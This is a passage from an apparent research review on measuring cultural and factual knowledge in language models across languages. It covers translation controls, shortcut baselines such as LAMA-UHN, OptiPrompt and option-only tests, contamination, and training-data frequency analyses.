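| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali (least data) | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French (most data) | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |
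| Average of the 13 languages | −0.79 | −0.04 | 0.75 |

On neutral questions, every model did better in English than in any other language. On cultural questions, the results were mixed, with Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42) doing best relative to English. The KnowledgeGap was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language. Unlike the other two gaps, it did not depend clearly on how much data a language has.

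### How far the control can be trusted

The neutral questions were translated from English into the other languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers the GlobalGap and raises the LocalGap, and both changes raise the KnowledgeGap. An effect of 0.2 on each gap would account for 0.4 of the average KnowledgeGap of 0.75.

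Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and removed the poor ones, which should reduce this effect. But translation quality can matter a good deal. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, replaced human translations with machine ones, and all 11 models scored lower, by 2% to 34% of the original score. Some of the published exam questions may also have been in the models' training data, most likely in the original language, which would bias the result in the same direction.

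A fixed effect of translation can't fully explain the KnowledgeGap, however, because the gap also varied between models that answered the same questions. In Chinese it was 1.44 for models from China and 0.74 for the others. In Arabic it was 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the others. More local text in the training data would produce this pattern, but so would more local exam questions.

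The neutral questions also include much more science and mathematics, and understanding a physics problem in Telugu may take different language skills from understanding a question about local law. The formula does not correct for lucky guesses, which raise low scores and so make differences between languages look smaller on whichever set is harder. The number of cultural questions ranges from 1,000 for Chinese to 75 for Polish and 73 for Japanese, so the results for some languages are imprecise.

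A different kind of control gives a similar result. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested ten models on LSQA, a benchmark with separate question sets for content tied to different languages. In raw accuracy, Korean and Hindi had no detectable advantage on their own questions. After adjustment for how well the models did with each combination of question and answer language, the advantage was 17 points for Korean and 19 for Hindi. This makes it more likely that the masked advantage is real, even if its size is uncertain.

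### Is a country's own language the best one to ask in?

Yin and colleagues found in 2022 that a country's own language was rarely the best one for asking a model about that country. *The Masked Advantage* does not directly overturn this, because the average LocalGap, the measure that matters to someone choosing a language, is almost zero. For languages with little data, English is still the better choice on average. The study also compares each local language only with English, so it can't test the claim in GeoMLAMA that the best language for a country may be a third one, such as Hindi for Kenya. But it does change how scores should be interpreted, since it implies that a low score in Persian is weak evidence that a model knows little about Iran.

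For stronger models, the older finding seems out of date. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English for most of the 13 languages. Their scores on the neutral questions dropped the least outside English, so that drop hid less of the local language's advantage on cultural questions. All five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also did better in that language.

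In most other comparisons with English, models also do better in the local language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on BLEnD's template questions. Compared with English, scores were 8.8 points higher in Chinese on questions about China and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, but about 1 point lower in Persian on questions about Iran. In MultiLoKo, which has separately written local questions for 31 languages, eight of the 11 models did better in the local language, most of them by 2 to 6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point gain is probably misleading, because the test requires an exact match and chat models often departed from the required format in English.

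In *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. The model could search the web, so the local language may have led it to better pages. Many of the questions also don't name the country, and translating them into English removes a strong clue about which one is meant. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports a modest gain from using local languages to predict what people in 16 societies consider appropriate, with the average correlation with survey results across societies rising by 0.04 to 0.12.

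The original language of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. GeoMLAMA and Macaron started from English questions and found no general advantage for local languages, whereas MultiLoKo and CulturALL started mostly from questions in the local languages and did find one. A fairer test would translate each local question into English and back, so that the model saw a translation in both languages.

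A local advantage could also arise without better knowledge of the country. Chinese text about weddings is mostly about Chinese weddings, so a question in Chinese could make "red" more likely whichever country it names. The language of a question does seem to affect which culture a model's answer reflects. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the same general request for advice got culturally different answers in different languages. A model that always gave the local answer would do well on questions in Chinese about China but badly on questions in Chinese about the United States.

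When Ying and colleagues ran this kind of check in Spanish, seven of their eight models did better on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 74.5% on the United States and 58.9% on Spain. The two countries share some answers, which makes the check less strict, but a model that always gave the answer for Spain would be unlikely to score this high on the United States. At least in Spanish, the models' answers depended on the country in the question as well as its language.

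## Tests for guessing without knowledge

Asking about Spain and the United States in the same language is one way to check whether a model is just repeating a habitual answer. Other controls remove something that helps a model guess, such as common answers, names that hint at the answer, the question itself or the country, and measure the remaining score. Researchers developed most of these controls on BERT, and some have since applied similar ones to current models and cultural benchmarks.

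### When most answers are the same

Suppose a test covers the native languages of 100 people. Sixty are French and speak French, 20 are Egyptian and speak Arabic, 10 are Korean and speak Korean, and 10 are Kenyan and speak Swahili. One system always answers "French". Another has learned the native languages of 60% of the people from each country and is wrong about the rest. A third has no information about these people but guesses from their names and is right for 80% of them. The last column of the table gives their scores on a balanced set, which has the same number of questions for each answer.

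| System | All 100 | France | Egypt | Korea | Kenya | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "French" | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Knows 60% of the people | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guesses from names | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, is 60% here. An overall score of 60% is therefore no evidence of knowledge, but comparing scores with the baseline can't reveal that one of the two systems at 60% does know something. The balanced set separates the two systems, but building it from these 100 people means keeping only ten from each country. Scoring each country separately also distinguishes them and uses all the data, but with only ten Kenyans, a true score of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. None of these checks detects the system that guesses from names.

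Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a balanced counterpart to LAMA with the same 41 relations. BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, but its predictions were almost as concentrated on a few answers. On average, its five most frequent answers to a relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, where the five most common correct answers cover only 8% of the questions.

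Common answers therefore inflate LAMA scores. But always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA and only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's lead over this baseline grew from 8 points to 15. BERT must have used the subject in many of its answers, though it could sometimes have been guessing from the subject's name. WIKI-UNI also gives more weight to rare answers, which probably makes its facts more obscure, so even a model with no habitual answers might score somewhat lower on it than on LAMA.

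### Names that give the answer away

Poerner and colleagues created LAMA-UHN (short for "unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA, to remove the advantage of guessing from names. One of its two filters deletes questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". This filter removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The other filter uses BERT's associations with people's names. For the actor Jean Marais, BERT completes the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]" and does the same for "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers for either name, the filter deletes the question about Marais's native language. The filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

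BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. In the comparison by Kassner and colleagues, which used candidate lists, the score fell from 38.5% to 29.0%. Most of the drop in the original study came from the first filter, so answers that appear in the subject's name helped BERT more than subtler clues about nationality.

The drop doesn't prove that BERT had guessed the deleted answers, since it could have both stored Marais's native language and associated his name with French. The remaining facts might also be harder. To check this, Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that replaces the subject's name with a vector (a list of numbers) derived from Wikipedia. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that the loss of helpful names, rather than greater difficulty, caused most of BERT's drop. The check is imperfect because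 this version could not copy "Fiat" from "Fiat Multipla", so it had fewer correct answers to lose when such questions were deleted.

A newer model may have learned associations between names and countries that BERT lacks, so it could still guess some of the answers in LAMA-UHN. Rerunning the filter for each model would solve this, but the models would then be tested on different sets of questions.

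Guessing from a name can also be a legitimate use of knowledge. Safavi and Koutra leave open which cues a test should allow. A model can use accurate information about Japanese names to infer that Harumi Inoue is probably a Japanese citizen, and that answer may be useful. But the inference requires no information about Inoue in particular, so the answer shouldn't count as evidence that the model has stored biographical facts.

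### Prompts that favour common answers

Optimised prompts raise LAMA scores, but perhaps by favouring answers that are common in the test. Cao and colleagues checked this with their prompts that hide the subject. The closer BERT's answers to these prompts were to the overall mix of gold answers, the better the prompt scored with the subject included. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, LAMA's template "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. Many people work where they were born, but the higher-scoring template doesn't mention work.

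Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether prompt optimisation can produce right answers from a model that has never learned any facts. They used AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a prompt with vectors that it adjusts during training. OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 48.6%. It also got some answers right with a network that had BERT's design but random parameters, mostly by making the network produce the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right with this network, but got some right when only the word vectors were random.

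These answers must have come from the facts used to train the prompts, even though none of those facts were in the test. Two simple programs show how this is possible. One learned the most common answer to each relation from the training facts and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers and scored 24.6%. It got 62% of the questions about manufacturers right by learning, for example, that a name containing "BMW", such as the BMW M Coupe, goes with the answer BMW.

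Zhong and colleagues classed a question as easy if this second program could answer it, or if a BERT could do so after they gave it random parameters or random word vectors and trained it on the same facts. The table shows BERT-base's scores on the easy and hard questions.

| Prompts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
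| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over LAMA's templates on the easy questions but only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Its prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" every time. OptiPrompt's gain of 9 points on the hard questions is better evidence, though Zhong and colleagues caution that there may be other ways to predict those answers from the training facts.

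### Word vectors that never receive the question

*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) compares BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. To complete "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", the fastText program takes the vector for "Paris" and picks the country with the most similar vector from a list of candidates. It receives only the subject and the list, so it has no information about which relation the question concerns.

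This program scored 41.2% on LAMA, compared with 39.6% for BERT-base and 22.0% for the majority baseline. It also led on LAMA-UHN, by 33.4% to 30.7%. In all nine other languages tested, it beat multilingual BERT, which scored below the majority baseline in six of them.

Associations between words can therefore produce a score on LAMA at least as high as BERT's. BERT may still use more than such associations, because the two systems may be right about different questions. When Dufter and colleagues removed the questions with the most common answer for each relation, BERT's score fell to 35.7% while the fastText program's rose to 42.5%. The comparison also depends on conditions that favour fastText. It beat BERT with vocabularies of 500,000 and a million tokens but not with 250,000, and scored only 26.9% with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. It also needs the candidate list to limit it to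 the right type of answer, which BERT can often work out from the sentence.

If the candidate lists are the same, a program that ignores the relation must give the same answer to "was born in" and "died in". A model that gets both right for many people who were born in one city and died in another must be using more than an association between the person and a place. Reporting how often a model gets both questions right for such people would show this, but average scores for each relation do not.

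### Negated and misleading sentences

Adding "not" to a sentence should change the answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) added it to LAMA's templates and found that BERT often gave the same answer anyway. BERT-large's top answer was "fly" for both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]". Its top answer stayed the same for 23% of the questions about capitals, 45% of those about relations with one answer per subject (such as birthplaces), and 54% of those about many-to-many relations.

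They also put a misleading word, or "misprime", in front of the sentence. With "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", BERT's answer became "talk". The table shows how many questions BERT-large still got right, out of those it had answered correctly without the extra word.

| Text added before the question | Capitals | Other relations with one answer per subject | Birthplaces (Google-RE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 87% | 78% | 88% |
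| The answer to another question of the same type | 79% | 52% | 55% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | 70% | 40% | 0.5% |
| The same wrong answer and 20 neutral sentences | 72% | 59% | 2% |

BERT's answers about capitals were fairly robust, but it lost nearly all its correct answers about birthplaces when the misprime was a wrong answer to which it already gave a high probability. This fits the other evidence that BERT had learned many capitals but often guessed birthplaces. However, the test may exaggerate how weak its knowledge was. BERT learned to predict text, and a word at the start of a text often does appear again later, so repeating it can be a good prediction even if it makes the sentence false. Fouilhé and colleagues tested newer models similarly, by putting false statements about capitals before a question, and the results depended heavily on the question's wording.

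A model may also fail a negated question because it handles "not" poorly rather than because it lacks the fact. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base further on pairs of Wikipedia sentences and their negated copies, lowering the probability of the original word in the negated copy. On the T-REx part of LAMA, the error rate for negated questions fell from 21.4% to 11.9%, while the score on ordinary questions stayed at about 29%. BERT originally completed "iOS is not developed by [MASK]" with "Apple", but after the training it answered "Microsoft". Failure on a negated question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the fact.

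### Answering without the question

Most current cultural tests are multiple-choice, so researchers can hide the question and show only the options. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this with *CulturalBench*, which has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. They compared a vector for each option with one for the country's name and picked the most similar option, much as Dufter and colleagues had done with fastText. This method scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It would tend to choose "chopsticks" for China whether the question was about eating or about gifts.

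To make such guessing harder, Chiu and colleagues also presented each option separately as true or false, and counted a question as correct only if the model judged all four options correctly. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version and 61.4% on the true-or-false version. Chiu and colleagues suspect that guessing raised the multiple-choice score. But the true-or-false version is marked more strictly, as Macaron's paired statements are, so the drop doesn't measure how many answers o1 guessed. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time would get all four right on only about 61% of the questions if its mistakes were independent.

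The multiple-choice part of SemEval-2026 Task 7 seems open to the same shortcut, because Ousidhoum and colleagues took each of the four options from a different country or region. In Macaron, the options normally share one culture.

GeoMLAMA gives every country the same answer options, so a model can't tell from the options alone which country a question is about. Showing it only the options would therefore detect only answers it favors whatever the country. A better control for cultural tests is to show the country and the options and hide the rest of the question.

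A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using real knowledge. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a list of options containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it has worked out that the question is probably about recycling. To tell these cases apart, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the options alone and also guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when the models chose correctly but guessed a different question. Another model compared the guessed question with the real one, and the best model at this task agreed with human judges 82% of the time. None of the 12 benchmarks they audited was cultural.

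Shortcuts also depend on how people write the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, describes a 2024 experiment in which models shown only the answer options beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, with no evidence that they had memorised the questions. But the paper found no such advantage on one legal benchmark, and attributes this to the way that benchmark's options are written.

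Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to use the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide when models reasoned only before seeing the options, so a simple precaution is to show the options after the model has reasoned. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that even with the full question, models often used the same strategies as when they had only the options.

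### Leaving out the country

Removing the country's name, as Yin and colleagues did with GeoMLAMA, shows what a model assumes by default. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that when four models rated 150 everyday scenarios with no society named, three gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, which was second closest for the fourth. In *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how people in different countries feel about events, models given English prompts without a country were most accurate for the United States, Mexico and Germany, and less accurate for the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. A model may therefore score well on the United States by relying on its defaults, without specific knowledge of American customs.

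The default can also change with the language of the prompt. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, removed the country from BLEnD questions and asked them in eight languages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the answers scored 0.31 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. A baseline without the country therefore has to be measured separately in each language.

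*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) found that naming the country improved Llama 3 8B's performance on cultural questions but lowered GPT-5's. The paper suggests that GPT-5's training may have made it favour Western defaults and respond less to the country's name.

A test can also keep the country in the prompt and remove other information. NormAd has 2,615 short stories about etiquette, and the model has to say whether an action is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when the prompt contained the relevant rule and 65.3% when it contained only the country. GPT-5.6's score fell from 89.5% to 55.9%.

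Much of the drop comes from the test's design rather than a lack of cultural knowledge. For 797 stories, the right answer is "neither" because the rule paired with the story doesn't apply to it, and a model that can't see the rule has no sound way to tell. Gemini got all 797 wrong, so to score 65.3% overall it must have got about 94% of the other 1,818 right. The audit did not include prompts that omitted both the rule and the country, so some of that 94% may reflect general ideas about politeness rather than knowledge of particular countries.

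### Whether the model has seen the test

A model may also do well because its training data included the test itself, a problem known as contamination. Learning from a web page that Paris is the capital of France isn't contamination, since a knowledge test is supposed to detect that kind of learning. The two are hard to tell apart in fill-in-the-blank tests because a completed item can be an ordinary sentence. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT's training text may have contained some of LAMA's sentences. But a model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training data. *BERT-kNN* (2020) added a search of Wikipedia to BERT and raised its LAMA score by about 10 points, even though BERT had already trained on Wikipedia.

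Balepur and colleagues searched the web for pages that contain both a published multiple-choice question and its answer, excluding pages that only state the relevant fact. They found such pages for 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The true figure is probably higher, because their automated search missed many questions that people could find by hand. Across the benchmarks, models tended to be more accurate on questions that were online. Memorisation is a likely reason, though these questions could also be easier.

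Outsiders can rarely check the training data of commercial models, so they have to infer contamination. *MSQA* (2026), a set of cultural questions in 11 languages, checks whether its content is available in English, but acknowledges that this can't rule out contamination. *MCEval* generates its questions dynamically to reduce the risk.

A model that has memorised the English version of a benchmark may also do better on its translations, but researchers still understand this effect poorly, according to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026). If the benefit is smaller in translation, contamination would exaggerate the model's advantage in English. If it carries over fully, a high score in Swahili could come from having seen the English test.

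## Comparisons with word counts in training text

A model's score reflects surface statistics if its answers follow how often words occur together in its training text, even where this leads to wrong answers. Researchers can check this when the training text is public, as it is for BERT, GPT-J (an open model from 2021) and the OLMo models. For commercial chatbots, an open collection can be a rough substitute for the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to thousands of quiz questions in five large collections and found that the counts were closely correlated between collections (0.87 to 0.97).

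### GeoMLAMA's counts and reporting bias

Yin and colleagues used word counts to explain why their models did not default to American answers and why a country's own language was rarely the best language for questions about that country. They counted words for only one of their 16 concepts, staple food. In English Wikipedia, "staple food" occurs 1,040 times with "rice" and 33 times with "bread". A model that followed these counts would answer "rice" for every country, which is right for China and wrong for the United States. In Chinese Wikipedia, the counts are nearly equal, at 33 and 37.

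They attribute the second result to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out the obvious. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the examples of green grass, which writers seldom mention because everyone assumes it, and plane crashes, which get far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes. Similarly, Indians have little reason to mention which side of the car their drivers sit on.

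If this is right, Chinese text should mention China's staple food less often than English text does. Yin and colleagues counted how often the words for the food, "staple food" and the country occur together. The table adds rates, calculated from the 72.5 million sentences in their English Wikipedia corpus and the 9.5 million in their Chinese one.

| Words | English: count | English: per 100 million sentences | Chinese: count | Chinese: per 100 million sentences |
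|---|---|---|---|---|
| rice, staple food, China | 25 | 34 | 3 | 32 |
| bread, staple food, United States | 7 | 10 | 3 | 32 |

For China, the two rates are almost the same, but the rate in Chinese is based on only three occurrences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 92. For the United States, the rate is three times higher in Chinese, as reporting bias predicts, but a split at least this skewed towards Chinese would occur about 10% of the time if the true rates were equal.

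*The World of an Octopus* (2021) provides better evidence that reporting bias exists. It compared the colours that writers gave to objects in texts with the colours that people gave when asked. By most measures, the texts matched people's judgments less well for objects with one usual colour than for objects that come in several, as one would expect if writers mention a colour mainly when readers couldn't guess it.

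A simpler explanation for the advantage of English in GeoMLAMA is that there is more English text. Even if English and Chinese Wikipedia mention rice as China's staple food at the same rate, English Wikipedia has eight times as many mentions because it is much larger. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage for English in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write statements about daily life in several countries, and native speakers judged whether each was specific to the country. For Egypt, 57% of the English statements were judged specific, but only 13% of the Arabic ones. For China, it was 81% in English and 59% in Chinese, while Indonesian did slightly better than English. Tonga and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training text in the local languages, though they did not measure this.

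### Does co-occurrence cause the answers?

A correlation between word counts and answers proves little, because a fact can produce both. "Paris" and "France" occur together in 31,535 sentences of BERT's training text, partly because Paris is the capital, and BERT may answer "France" because it has learned that. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two. They tested whether BERT and similar models favour:

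- the object from a sentence that appeared word for word in the training text (exact match);
- the object that occurs most often with the template's wording, whatever the subject (pattern and object);
- the object that occurs most often with the subject, whatever the wording (subject and object).

The most direct test would be to change the counts and retrain the model, but this is expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what they assume influences what. In theirs, facts influence how often words occur together, which influences the training text, the model and finally its prediction. The graph determines which other influences, Z, they have to hold constant in order to estimate the effect of X on Y from existing data:

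P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over all values z, and "do(X)" means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. In the subject-and-object test, Y is whether the model predicts a particular object, X is whether that object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Z is the number of sentences containing both, grouped into five bands. The method compares the object that appears most often with each subject to the one that appears second most often. For the web browser Safari, these are Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256).

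Elazar and colleagues also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", sentences that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]" instead of "[X] is a product of [Y]". If a model still answers with the word that appears most often with [X] in the training text, its answer probably doesn't depend on the wording. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points.

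| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERTs | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Largest ALBERT (a variant of BERT) | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's data | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

They interpret 18.5 as the percentage of BERT-base's predictions that are based on the object that appears most often with the subject. The subject-and-object effect was close to zero in models with random parameters, so it comes from training. But its size doesn't depend only on the training text, because RoBERTa trained on the same text and showed less than a third of BERT's effect.

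The subject-and-object effect was strongest for manufacturers (58 points), capitals (58) and continents (51), and was only 2 points for places of birth. BERT often guesses birthplaces from people's names, which this method doesn't measure, so the small effect doesn't mean that BERT knows birthplaces better than capitals. The figure for manufacturers is probably high partly because many product names contain the manufacturer's name.

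The figures for capitals and continents are also hard to interpret, because some of the anti-patterns just add "not", and failing a negated question is poor evidence that BERT lacks the fact. The method also depends on the graph including every important influence, an assumption Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they can't test.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Before retraining a model, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

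They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, which made up about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those with few, which the model answered poorly either way. This is strong evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. However, deleting a document about Dante and Florence removes both the statement that Dante was born there and the co-occurrence of the two names, so the experiment can't show which of them the model had used.

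In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of count to 12 languages. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts and, for each fact, counted the training documents containing both its subject and its object. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

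Frequency is much less useful for predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues tested a rule that predicts recall if the fact's count is above a threshold. The rule was right for 82% of the facts in English, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so always predicting recall would have done almost as well. In Arabic the rule was right for 83%, and nearly all its errors were on facts that the model recalled despite a low count.

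Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprising successes to transfer from English. Their evidence is that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these successes than for rare facts it got wrong. But the successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, which are the easiest to guess.

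### Counts for countries, food and clothing

The effect of frequency on geographical answers is clearest in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text of the OLMo-2 models mentions France about three times as often (211.5 million times against 67.3 million). Choosing the country with more mentions is still often a good guess, because area and number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales across 215 countries and territories.

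Chan and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text mixed with a few correct comparisons. The models first favoured the country they had seen more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. When the researchers evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the initial preference became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. Because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, this is direct evidence that frequency causes the initial preference.

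When trained on ordinary text, the small models never fully stopped favoring the country that appeared more often in that text. Even late in training, they were more accurate when that country was the right answer. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every task and size.

The closest study for customs is *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model complete templates such as "My neighbor is [culture]. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" many times for each of 110 cultures. They searched the model's training text for documents that mention a food or garment from the completions near the culture's name and are mainly about that culture. If one culture had an unusually large share of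 an item's documents, they classed the item as memorised for that culture.

Memorised items made up an average of 4% of the food answers and under 1% of the clothing answers. Items that the model gave for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Nearly all of these common garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the memorised ones. The number of memorised foods for a culture correlated at 0.67 with the number of documents that mention the culture. Memorised foods appeared in 42% of the answers for Mexico, the highest share, and in none for Trinidad. The model also gave items from well-documented cultures for other cultures, such as kimonos for South Korea.

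These figures show how generic the answers are rather than how many are wrong. A generic answer such as jeans can be correct, since many people in every country wear them. Li and colleagues also count biryani as an Indian dish that the model carried over to Pakistan, though people eat it there too. Some correlation with frequency is to be expected because their definition of "memorised" is based on counts, and a culture that few documents mention can seldom appear in a large share of the documents about any item.

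### Which wrong answers a model gives

People also learn common facts best. More people can name the capital of France than the capital of Bhutan, mostly because they have come across it more often, but they still know it. People can even pick up reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflected the incomplete information in sighted people's language. Accuracy should therefore correlate with frequency whether a model learns facts or only which words go together.

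Kandpal and colleagues compared their models with people who had the necessary text in front of them. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder to understand. The comparison didn't test whether people remember rare facts as well as common ones.

A model's mistakes are more informative. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J on LAMA and checked whether its wrong answers occurred with the subject more often than the correct answers did. For example, it answered that the film *La Promesse* came from France (which occurs with the title in 3,420 documents) rather than Belgium (87 documents). It placed the town of Were Ilu in Israel (254 documents) rather than Ethiopia (129).

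Overall, 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers were more frequent companions of the subject than the right answer was. Simple co-occurrence therefore can't explain most of its mistakes. The share rose to 95% for facts whose right answer appears in fewer than one in 64 of the documents that mention the subject. Kang and Choi conclude that co-occurrence is most harmful for rare facts, but part of this rise is unavoidable. If the right answer is the least frequent candidate, every wrong answer is more frequent, even one chosen at random. A fair test needs to compare the result with the share expected from random errors:

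expected share = (wrong candidates more frequent than the gold answer) ÷ (all wrong candidates)

Suppose a question about mourning clothes in China offers eight colours, and "red" and "black" occur with "Chinese" more often than the gold answer, "white". A model that made errors at random would pick one of those two colours in 2 out of 7 errors, or 29%. If a model picked the more frequent colours in 80% of its errors on many questions like this, it would be following the counts, whereas a share of about 29% would mean its errors had some other cause.

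The same counts can also provide a baseline for accuracy. Kang and Choi wrote a program that ignores the question's wording and picks the candidate that occurs in the most documents with the subject. With LAMA's candidate lists, it got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. LAMA's facts come from sentences that contain both the subject and the answer, which makes such a program more likely to be right.

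## What models store and what they use

Scores and word counts don't show how a model produces its answers. With open models, researchers can examine the calculations that lead to an answer, or alter them and see whether the answer changes. Other researchers study conversations to see whether a model uses its stored knowledge about a country when the user's question doesn't mention any country.

### How to look inside a model

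A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers, usually several dozen. In the first part of each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. The second part, called the feed-forward part, processes each token separately, and its units are often called neurons.

An attention head gives each token it can draw on a score z, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

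weight of token i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

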